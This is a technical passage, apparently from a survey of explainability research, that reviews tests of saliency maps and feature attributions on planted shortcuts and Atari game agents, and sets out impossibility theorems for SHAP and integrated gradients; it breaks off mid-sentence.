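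| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV had an advantage here because someone must name a concept before TCAV can test it.

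The explanations were of some use to people who had received no warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both models a median of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a developer who gives a model that rating may still deploy it.

### Can a classifier find the shortcut in the maps?

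Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain information about a shortcut even if people can't see it. They replace the human user with a classifier that takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a network trained to rely on the shortcut or from a normal one. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new networks, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

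For each planted artifact (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on pictures of simple shapes. They used the explanations of 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier and those of the other 30 to test it.

They first tried both kinds of measure on made-up heatmaps. Some were ideal, marking a planted stripe whenever the network used it, and others contained only random noise.

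| Heatmaps | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | Explainer divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

The three older measures barely separate a perfect explanation from noise. This may be partly because of how the maps were scaled. SSIM includes small constants, and two maps count as nearly identical if their values are tiny compared with these constants. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.00023 between two noise images, so their figures may not have this problem. Still, anyone reporting these measures should include a random map as a control.

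With real explanations, integrated gradients scored between 0.717 and 0.831 on one collection of shapes and between 0.987 and 1.00 on the other. On the second collection, the classifier succeeded even on images that had no artifact and belonged to a class the shortcut didn't involve. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could use.

This shows that the maps carry information about the networks, but it hardly contradicts the 2022 study. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled networks with the same artifact, so it was not tested on an unknown shortcut. A developer who has one suspicious network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such training set. The classifier can also score highly when the maps are not faithful. A method that returned a blank image for every spurious network and a grey one for every normal network would score 1.0, even though its maps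 would not show which features the networks used.

### Rules that involve several objects

A planted watermark tests whether a saliency map can find one feature. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) test whether maps can represent a rule that combines several. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small images with a black background that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all in random positions. They trained networks on seven rules and checked each network's accuracy separately on each combination of objects to confirm that it had learned the intended rule.

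Each of the two simple rules depends on one object, either the large box or the letter. The five complex rules combine objects. In one of them, if the large box is present, the answer is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for A and 1 for B. A map succeeds if more than half its attribution falls on the relevant objects.

On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Adding irrelevant objects to an image shifted attribution away from the relevant one, although the rule stayed the same. On the complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded for every combination of objects, and only on the rule that depends on whether both boxes are present. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object in every image,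 so a user could not have told the seven rules apart.

Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Under the rule above, an image with the large box and an A gets the answer 0. Removing either one leaves the answer at 0. Only adding the small box would change it, but the small box could appear almost anywhere, so no particular pixels represent its absence. Kim and colleagues nevertheless count the large box as the correct explanation.

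The image with the large box and a B is a fairer test. Removing the box changes the answer from 0 to 1 and removing the B doesn't change it, so the box is what matters. Thirteen of the 15 versions of saliency methods did worst on this combination, and most of them gave the B more attribution than the box.

### Watermarks in recent studies

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question what it means when a map highlights a watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark was uninformative. In the third, no training pictures had a watermark. Only the first network learned a shortcut, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

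The maps highlighted the watermark in all three settings. The watermark's presence in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in its relative attribution, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, behaved much like an edge detector.

Some of these results are stronger evidence against the maps than others. The network that had never seen a watermark did respond to watermarks. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 when most of the dogs and few of the cats had watermarks, so a faithful map should assign the watermark some importance. The network from the second setting is a better test, because its AUC stayed at about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image. Even this network may have used the watermark's pixels to correct for the watermark, much as the linear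 model in the ROAR experiment corrected for a disturbance. The study is most convincing as a warning to users that a highlighted watermark is not evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

Other studies vary how strongly a network relies on the planted feature. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) added a watermark to different shares of the training images for a horse-zebra classifier. With 25% of the images watermarked, the watermark ranked about 2.3 among 12 image segments, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest shares, it ranked 1.5 and changed accuracy by 50 points. The ranking detected slight reliance on the watermark but barely distinguished it from total reliance.

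*ICON decomposition* (2026) trained ten networks with increasing reliance on a microscope artifact. Its concept-based score rose with that reliance and stayed near zero for a timestamp that was absent from the training data. Three rival methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between a clean network and one that used the artifact. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to regions of particular training images, and report that this exposed planted patches that ordinary attribution missed. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) plants a copyright tag in a known position to test methods that edit an image until the prediction changes.

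### From planted features to natural ones

Yang and Kim argue that planted features make an easy test, so a method that fails it will probably fail on real images too, but passing it doesn't guarantee success. The SMERF results are consistent with this. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst scores fell further, and no method came near the 50% threshold in its worst cases, even for the simple rules.

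Natural shortcuts also lack some of the properties that make planted ones easy to find. A watermark has edges, stays in a known region and has no substitute elsewhere in the image, whereas the X-ray network could recognise a hospital from most parts of the picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists further examples, such as the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, and cites work showing that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. The blurred backgrounds and the noise are the planted features most similar to these natural shortcuts, and maps generally did worse on them than on tags and squares.

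However, a method that fails on one of these models won't always fail on an ordinary one. It may be unable to show a missing watermark but still be good at showing a beak, because a network trained on random labels doesn't need to learn what a tern looks like and may differ a good deal from one trained to identify birds.

*SpurBreast* (2025) uses real features instead of planted ones. It selects breast MRI scans for training so that a characteristic such as the patient's ethnicity correlates with the presence of a tumour, and keeps a random group of 150 patients for testing. A network that does well on scans selected in the same way but badly on the test patients has probably used the correlation. The images are natural, but there is no ground truth for checking an explanation map, because nobody knows which pixels reveal ethnicity and the network can also use the tumour.

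Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train one that must use a known feature and check that their explanation method finds it. This test is most informative if the known feature resembles the fault they are worried about. A hospital concerned about metal tokens could add tokens to its own X-rays, but one concerned about differences between scanners should add a faint change across the whole image.

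## Changing the game state to test saliency claims about Atari agents

An Atari 2600 game draws each picture from a small set of variables, such as the position of a ball, so a tester can change one variable and let the game draw the new picture. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to test what researchers had inferred from saliency maps of game-playing agents. The agents had learned to play by reinforcement learning, finding out by trial and error which actions bring reward.

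### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues looked through 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

In the racing game Enduro, the bright area of the saliency map moved from the cars to the mileage counter when only 13 cars remained to overtake, and the researchers wrote that "the agent celebrates in advance". Another claim was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues call this second claim unfalsifiable, because it's unclear what result would show that the agent had made no such mistake. Swapping the diver for an enemy and checking whether the agent acted the same way could perhaps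 make it testable.

One of the three claims with further evidence was about Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze. The maps suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent passed the pellet without eating it.

Saliency maps remain popular for explaining agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) infers from the brightness of one input, the target location, that the agent's focus "has shifted entirely to achieving the goal".

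### Changing pixels and changing the game

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a causal graph:

$$\text{game state} \to \text{pixels} \to \text{action scores} \to \text{action} \to \text{next game state}$$

Saliency methods intervene on the pixels, and the study used three of them. Jacobian saliency is the gradient. Perturbation saliency works like occlusion but blurs a small region, and object saliency covers a whole object, such as an enemy. The game would never produce most of these altered images, so they are off-distribution inputs.

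Pixel changes are also poorly suited to testing claims about concepts. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks, and a gap through the rows, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top. Blurring the tunnel hides the missing bricks, the route to the top and the location of both, so we can't tell from the agent's response which of these mattered. Moving the tunnel changes its location but keeps the missing bricks and the route to the top.

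Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint to see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the player to a new position |

In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally alters relevant things besides its target. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. For example, mirroring Breakout preserves the concept "tunnel" but not "tunnel on the left". Changing the game state can also produce a picture unfamiliar to the agent, such as a pattern of bricks that it never creates in its own games.

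### A template for claims

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating them in a fixed form:

$$\text{concept } X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned representation } R,\ \text{resulting in behaviour } B$$

They wrote three claims this way. Two are about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies.

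| Game | Salient concept | Representation | Behaviour | Change to the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | A partly finished tunnel | Hitting the ball toward the tunnel | Move or mirror the bricks |
| Amidar | Displayed score | The score as a guide to the board | Following similar paths in each game | Alter the score |
| Amidar | Enemies | Which enemies are close | Avoiding collisions | Move the enemies |

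The experiments used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a tester can edit every variable, to change the game state. The agents were convolutional networks trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains one output to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

### The Breakout tunnel

The tunnel was salient in the original frame. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues expected the saliency to move with the tunnel, but it didn't. The tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks to the left and more salient when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirrored the whole scene. The saliency around the tunnel still didn't match the original. Unlike the Amidar tests, this one has no correlation or p-value to show how large the difference was.

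The expectation rests on an assumption about the agent, namely that it treats both sides of the screen alike. Let $Rx$ be the mirror image of frame $x$, and let $f$ be the agent's estimate of future reward. If $f(Rx) = f(x)$ for every frame, then differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla f(Rx) = R\,\nabla f(x),$$

so a correct gradient map must mirror along with the scene. But if the agent isn't symmetric, a correct map need not mirror. Suppose $f = 3t_R + t_L$, where $t_R$ is 1 if there is a tunnel on the right and $t_L$ is 1 if there is one on the left. Removing a tunnel on the right lowers $f$ by 3, and removing one on the left lowers it by 1. Occlusion maps that show these two values are both correct.

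Ordinary training doesn't force an agent to be symmetric, and an agent that usually digs its tunnels on one side gets little practice with the other. More recent evidence makes such an asymmetry plausible. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the console's memory to create variations of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. People improved greatly on 11 of the games, while IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

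Atrey and colleagues conclude that the tunnel hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". This conclusion about the agent is only as reliable as the saliency maps used as evidence for it. A more direct test would have counted how often the agent hit the ball toward the tunnel after the bricks had moved.

The saliency maps might also be wrong. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) randomised the weights of agents trained on four games in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. Maps from the blurring method that Atrey and colleagues used for their mirrored frames depended less on the output layer than occlusion maps did. As with image classifiers, a map that barely depends on the output layer is doubtful evidence of why the model made a decision.

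Huber and colleagues also object that Atrey and colleagues both formed and checked their hypotheses by inspecting maps manually. The objection applies to the Breakout test, but the Amidar tests measured saliency numerically.

### The displayed score in Amidar

The score at the edge of the Amidar screen was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a familiar sequence of moves, which could work because the game is deterministic. They altered the score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 samples. They correlated the change in reward with the change in the score's saliency, both relative to the original game.

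| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object saliency | Correlation, perturbation saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. With Jacobian saliency, the correlations were at most 0.286.

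In Atrey and colleagues' results, the object-saliency correlations are significant for every change except the fixed score (p = 0.20), although the paper describes them as insignificant for all but one change. The correlations are still weak, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from how Atrey and colleagues handled deaths. They set saliency to zero after the agent died and kept its last reward, so an early death lowered both saliency and reward.

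The map marked the score as important, and these results partly support it, since changing the score did harm the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues showed only that the brightness of the score isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave. This can be true even when the map is correct. Suppose an agent goes up when the score reads 20 and down when it reads 80, and has no preference when the score is covered. If the two preferences are equally strong, covering the score changes the outputs by the same amount in both cases, so the score is equally bright in both maps even though the actions are opposite.

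*STAR* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot steered by altering its network's hidden states. After the alteration, the network's attention maps looked similar to the originals, and the share of attention on the object the robot had to handle stayed close to its original value.

### The distance to enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues thought enemies looked brighter on the saliency maps when close to the player. They measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency means that closer enemies were brighter.

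| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, observed | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The value of −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would match the reported p-value of 0.35.)

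Moving the enemies had almost no effect for object saliency. Atrey and colleagues say the same of perturbation saliency, but the impression was partly right in that case. All five observed correlations are negative and highly significant, though weak. After the enemies had moved, only the first enemy's correlation remained significant (p = 0.01). That enemy was salient more often than the others, so it provided the most data. The p-values imply only about 110 to 150 measurements for each of the other four, so the test could have missed a weak effect.

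For Jacobian saliency, every entry for the moved enemies is exactly 0, including the p-values. A correlation of 0 can't have a p-value of 0, so either the saliency never varied or the calculation failed.

A saliency map can be correct without showing closer enemies as brighter. If the agent turns back whenever an enemy is in its passage, covering a distant enemy affects its action as much as covering a near one. The object-saliency result is therefore evidence against the observers' impression of the maps, but it does not establish whether the maps were accurate or whether the agent could avoid enemies.

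### Accurate maps and wrong stories

A person can draw the wrong conclusion from a saliency map that may be accurate. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), maps of agents trained to play Pong, a simple table-tennis game, marked the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agent follows the ball and aims it past the opponent. But when the researchers hid the opponent, the same agent could no longer return the ball.

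Blüml and colleagues explain that the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the agent had learned to estimate the ball's height from the paddle. The map correctly marked the paddle as important, but it was a mistake to assume that the agent used it as a human player would.

Saliency maps can also lead researchers to revise their explanation of an agent's behavior. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a Pong agent that its developers first thought was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. The agent's maps showed that it responded to little except its own paddle, which suggested that it was repeating a precise series of moves that always worked. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps this way, to generate hypotheses for later experiments.

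Without such experiments, users may be unable to tell an agent's goal from saliency maps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals, including one that tried to lose a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to pick the agent's goal from the four. People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations. For every goal, the most common answer after seeing the maps was wrong. The maps explained only the agent's next action, so even accurate ones might have contained little information about its goal.

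### Later tests on agents

Atrey and colleagues studied two games and one training method, and chose claims that seemed unusual, interesting or popular. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) compared four training methods, with ten Breakout agents for each. It summed the saliency of each object's pixels. At the end of training, the bricks had about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn the value of each action, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

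They then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall, which involved a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent. The maps therefore distinguished the agents that depended on the bricks' appearance from those that didn't. This is good evidence that maps can help compare agents, although it doesn't show what the bricks meant to an agent or whether it aimed at tunnels.

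Beylier and colleagues also tested agents in a version of Pong with two balls. In trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with the higher saliency. Some agents had never received a reward for the second ball, but their saliency maps still highlighted it and they sometimes played it.

In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a robot controller that takes camera images and a written instruction. They blurred random parts of the images to map which regions affected the robot's intended movement, then measured how much of the map fell on irrelevant regions such as the background. Across 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, the strongest result among the five thresholds they tried. The correlation might arise because unfamiliar tasks both lower success and spread out the maps.

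In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues altered the irrelevant regions and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 between changes in the map and changes in the movement. These are much higher than the Amidar correlations, but the method builds its maps from changes in movement, so some agreement is expected.

A saliency map of one frame also can't show which earlier event caused a later failure. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, examined a Pong agent that scored 21 points normally but only 15 when the screen sometimes went black. They replayed the game with the blackouts removed from different groups of time steps and used the Shapley rule to divide the drop in score among the steps. Only two of the 15 blackouts caused the drop, and one of them, at step 536, led to a lost point at step 600.

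Once a replay departs from the recorded game, all later steps come from the version without blackouts. Removing an early blackout can therefore remove later ones too, which makes it a fat-hand intervention. Some of the later blackouts' effects may then be attributed to the early one.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested claims about an agent without using a saliency map. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe in a game state and compared the agent's estimates of future reward for the four combinations. If the agent had learned the rule, the estimate should be highest with both items present. This held in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for random estimates. They left out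 states in which the agent had the materials to make a pickaxe, because a diamond would be valuable there even without a pickaxe.

These tests are falsifiable, as Atrey and colleagues wanted, but they still lack ground truth about the agent's network. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) provides ground truth about the console. It presents a rebuilt Atari console that lets a tester compute approximate gradients of the screen with respect to the console's memory. The rebuilt console reproduces all 64 supported games exactly, so a tester can check an explanation of how the console draws a picture against the known mechanism, but not an explanation of how the agent responds to that picture.

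## A proof that some attributions cannot predict the model's response

A loan applicant who sees a large positive attribution for income may conclude that earning more would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024) that such a conclusion can be no better than a guess if the attribution comes from SHAP, integrated gradients or any other method that satisfies completeness and linearity.

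### Completeness and linearity

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference input. If there are several reference inputs $X'$, the change is measured from the model's average output over them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$$

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows why the reference is necessary. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output, so every attribution should be 0. But without a reference, the attributions would have to add up to 5.

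Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues use the word, concerns additive models, which are sums of one-variable functions:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

A linear method gives feature $i$ the attribution it would get if $f_i$ were the whole model. For an additive model, the two properties together determine every attribution:

$$\phi_i(f,x) = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X'_i)]$$

Integrated gradients has both properties if the model is smooth enough. It isn't complete for a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, because the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and the average gradient misses the change. SHAP has both properties if it draws the missing features from their overall distribution. Versions that draw them from their distribution given the visible features are not linear. If $f = x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, such a version splits the credit equally between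 the two features, although the part of the model that depends on $x_2$ is zero.

### Two models with the same attribution

Compare $f(x) = x$ with $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$, using 0 as the reference input.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x$ | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | +1 |
| $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | −1 |

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so integrated gradients and SHAP give the feature an attribution of 1 in each. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$, which peaks at $x = 0.75$. The attribution depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the input, and these don't constrain the model's slope at the input.

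The size of the attribution is just as easy to change. Suppose a piecewise linear function rises from −4 at $x=0$ to 1.1 at $x=0.9$ and then falls with slope −1. Its output at $x=1$ is 1, so the attribution is 5. A function that rises from −4 to 0.9 over the same interval and then continues with slope +1 also has an output of 1 and an attribution of 5. Someone who knew both the output and the attribution still couldn't tell which way the model would respond to a small change in $x$.

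A SHAP attribution can change sign when the data distribution changes, even if the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person with $x_2 = 4$. The slope for $x_2$ at that point is −8, so a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the score. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between 2 and 5 in the data, the average of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the attribution is $-16 + 13 = -3$. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the attribution is +12. A person who took the positive value as advice to increase $x_2$ would lower their own score.

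### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a user wants a yes-or-no answer about how the model behaves near $x$, for example whether a small increase in feature $j$ raises the output. Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which the answer is yes and $H_0$ the set for which it is no. A decision rule $h$ reads the attributions and returns the probability of answering yes. Its sensitivity and specificity are its guaranteed chances of being right on the two sets:

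$$\text{Sens} = \inf_{f\in H_1} h(\phi(f,x)), \qquad \text{Spec} = \inf_{f\in H_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(f,x))\big)$$

The theorem states that every such rule satisfies

$$\text{Sens} + \text{Spec} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions already achieves a sum of 1. The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The explanation method is complete and linear in the sense above.
- The answer depends only on the model's outputs within a limited window around $x$.
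- The value of feature $j$ in the reference inputs lies outside that window at least some of the time.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the window with a wide range of values outside it. Piecewise linear functions with a few pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can compute them.

The proof extends the example with slopes of +1 and −1:

1. Choose one model from $H_1$ and one from $H_0$, both of which depend only on feature $j$. Every other feature then gets an attribution of 0.
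2. Change both models outside the window until $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')]$ has the same value for each. This doesn't affect the right answers, which depend only on the window.
3. The two models now have identical attributions, so the rule answers yes with the same probability $q$ for both.
4. The sensitivity is therefore at most $q$ and the specificity at most $1-q$, which add up to 1.

All the models in this argument are additive. On additive models, replacing one feature with its reference value (occlusion) gives the same attributions as integrated gradients, so the argument also applies to occlusion, even though occlusion isn't complete in general.

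Later papers sometimes misdescribe the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey take it to mean that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable, but on the additive models in the proof, all complete and linear methods with the same references agree exactly, and none of them shows the slope. Checking an attribution against a second such method would therefore not reveal this failure.

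Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result. When two features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. Retraining a model with another random seed can reverse which of the two features it relies on more. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse too, so it can't also be stable. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This informs users about the training procedure but may hide what the one model in use has learned.

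### Are trained models as awkward as the proof allows?

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every model in a class. A decision rule could fail on the two models in the proof and still be right about most models that people train. For instance, if a lender constrains its model's output never to fall as income rises, the model $g$ is ruled out, and we know without an attribution that more income can't hurt an applicant.

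Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attributions on trained neural networks. The two tasks were to determine whether changing a feature would improve a person's outcome, known as recourse, and whether a model relies on a spurious feature. The attributions they tested did about as well as random guessing, or worse. This is evidence that the theorem is relevant to trained networks and not only to contrived functions, and it is consistent with the failures of saliency maps on planted features. Attributions might still do better on models that are smoother or have fewer interactions.

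Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, studied how simple a model must be for an explanation of it to be informative. They suppose that a user knows the model's class and its output at one point. An explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the user would otherwise have to consider possible. For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. But if the model may also have wiggles of arbitrarily small amplitude, its gradient at a single point can take any value and is no longer informative.

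They found the same division for several explanation methods:

| Method | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Decision trees with a fixed maximum depth |

SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their one-variable parts are trees of unlimited depth. No finite number of explanations helps in the uninformative cases, because a sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation with a change to a tiny region and behave arbitrarily everywhere else.

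But every decision tree in use has a finite depth, and SHAP counts as informative for any fixed maximum depth, however large. Ruling out a single pattern of outputs is also a very weak requirement. These results show what kind of knowledge a user needs, but not whether a particular SHAP value is useful for a particular model. Günther and colleagues accept this, calling informativeness a necessary condition and leaving the amount of information to future work.

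Scientists often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. This can discard a feature the model depends on, even if its average is zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed such a model on ring-shaped data, where the feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point. This can happen because SHAP queries the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

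They also proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of the features' individual values, including combinations absent from the data, the model doesn't use the feature on any of them. By the formula for additive models, a zero at one point means only that $f_i(x_i)$ equals its average, while a zero at every point means that $f_i$ is constant. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values. This errs on the side of keeping features. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the model uses only $x_1$, the shuffled data will show that $x_1$ matters, although $x_2$ could replace it for every real input.

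### What the gradient answers

The gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes $f$ from $g$. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because it is not complete, and a nonzero gradient gives the right direction for tiny changes. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) finds the same contrast in networks of arguments that support or attack one another. Gradient-based scores correctly show how a small change in one argument's initial strength affects the comparison between two others, while scores based on removal or the Shapley rule can have the wrong sign.

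For larger changes it can be wrong. At $x = 0.7$, the slope of $g$ is +0.2, but raising $x$ to 1 lowers the output from 1.12 to 1. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, the gradient is sure to give the right direction for any step $s$ with

$$|s| < \frac{2\,|f'(x)|}{\beta}.$$

For $g$, $\beta$ is 4, so the limit on the step at $x = 0.7$ is 0.1. A step of 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, and a longer one lowers it. This explains why Günther and colleagues needed a bound on how fast the slope changes. Few users of a neural network know such a bound, and ReLU networks have none because their slope jumps at corners.

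### When a user wants the difference from the reference

An attribution of 1 correctly describes how far the output of both $f$ and $g$ has moved from its value at the reference, which is what some users want to know. If a black patch is a sensible reference for the metal token on an X-ray, the relevant question is how much the score would change if the patch replaced the token. The theorem doesn't cover this question, because the answer depends on the model's output at the reference. For an additive model that treats the token as one feature, completeness and linearity make the attribution equal to this change in score.

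They don't guarantee this when features interact, as in the earlier example $x_1x_2$, so occlusion is a better way to measure the effect of removing one feature.

Günther and colleagues point out that users tend to read explanations as predictions about other inputs. A doctor may read a large SHAP value for blood pressure as a sign of how a patient's predicted risk would change if treatment lowered their blood pressure. The doctor wants to compare the same patient before and after treatment, but the SHAP value compares the patient with a reference population.

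### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether another $5,000 of income would raise an applicant's score, a lender can run the model with and without the extra income and get the exact answer from two evaluations. For 20 features, 21 evaluations show how the model responds to changing each feature alone by a chosen amount, whereas exact SHAP values require about a million evaluations.

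Broader questions need more queries. Suppose a tester wants to know whether any value of a feature within its allowed range would change the output, and the values that do so make up a share $p$ of the range. The probability that $n$ random queries all miss them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5%, 59 queries have at least a 95% chance of finding such a value. If $p$ is 1%, it takes 299. When the values form one unbroken interval, 20 evenly spaced queries are certain to find one if $p$ is 5%, and 100 are if $p$ is 1%.

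The tester doesn't usually know $p$, but a limit on the model's slope provides a lower bound. If the slope never exceeds $L$ and the output somewhere differs by at least $\varepsilon$ from its present value, it must also differ at all points within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$. For a range of length $R$, this gives

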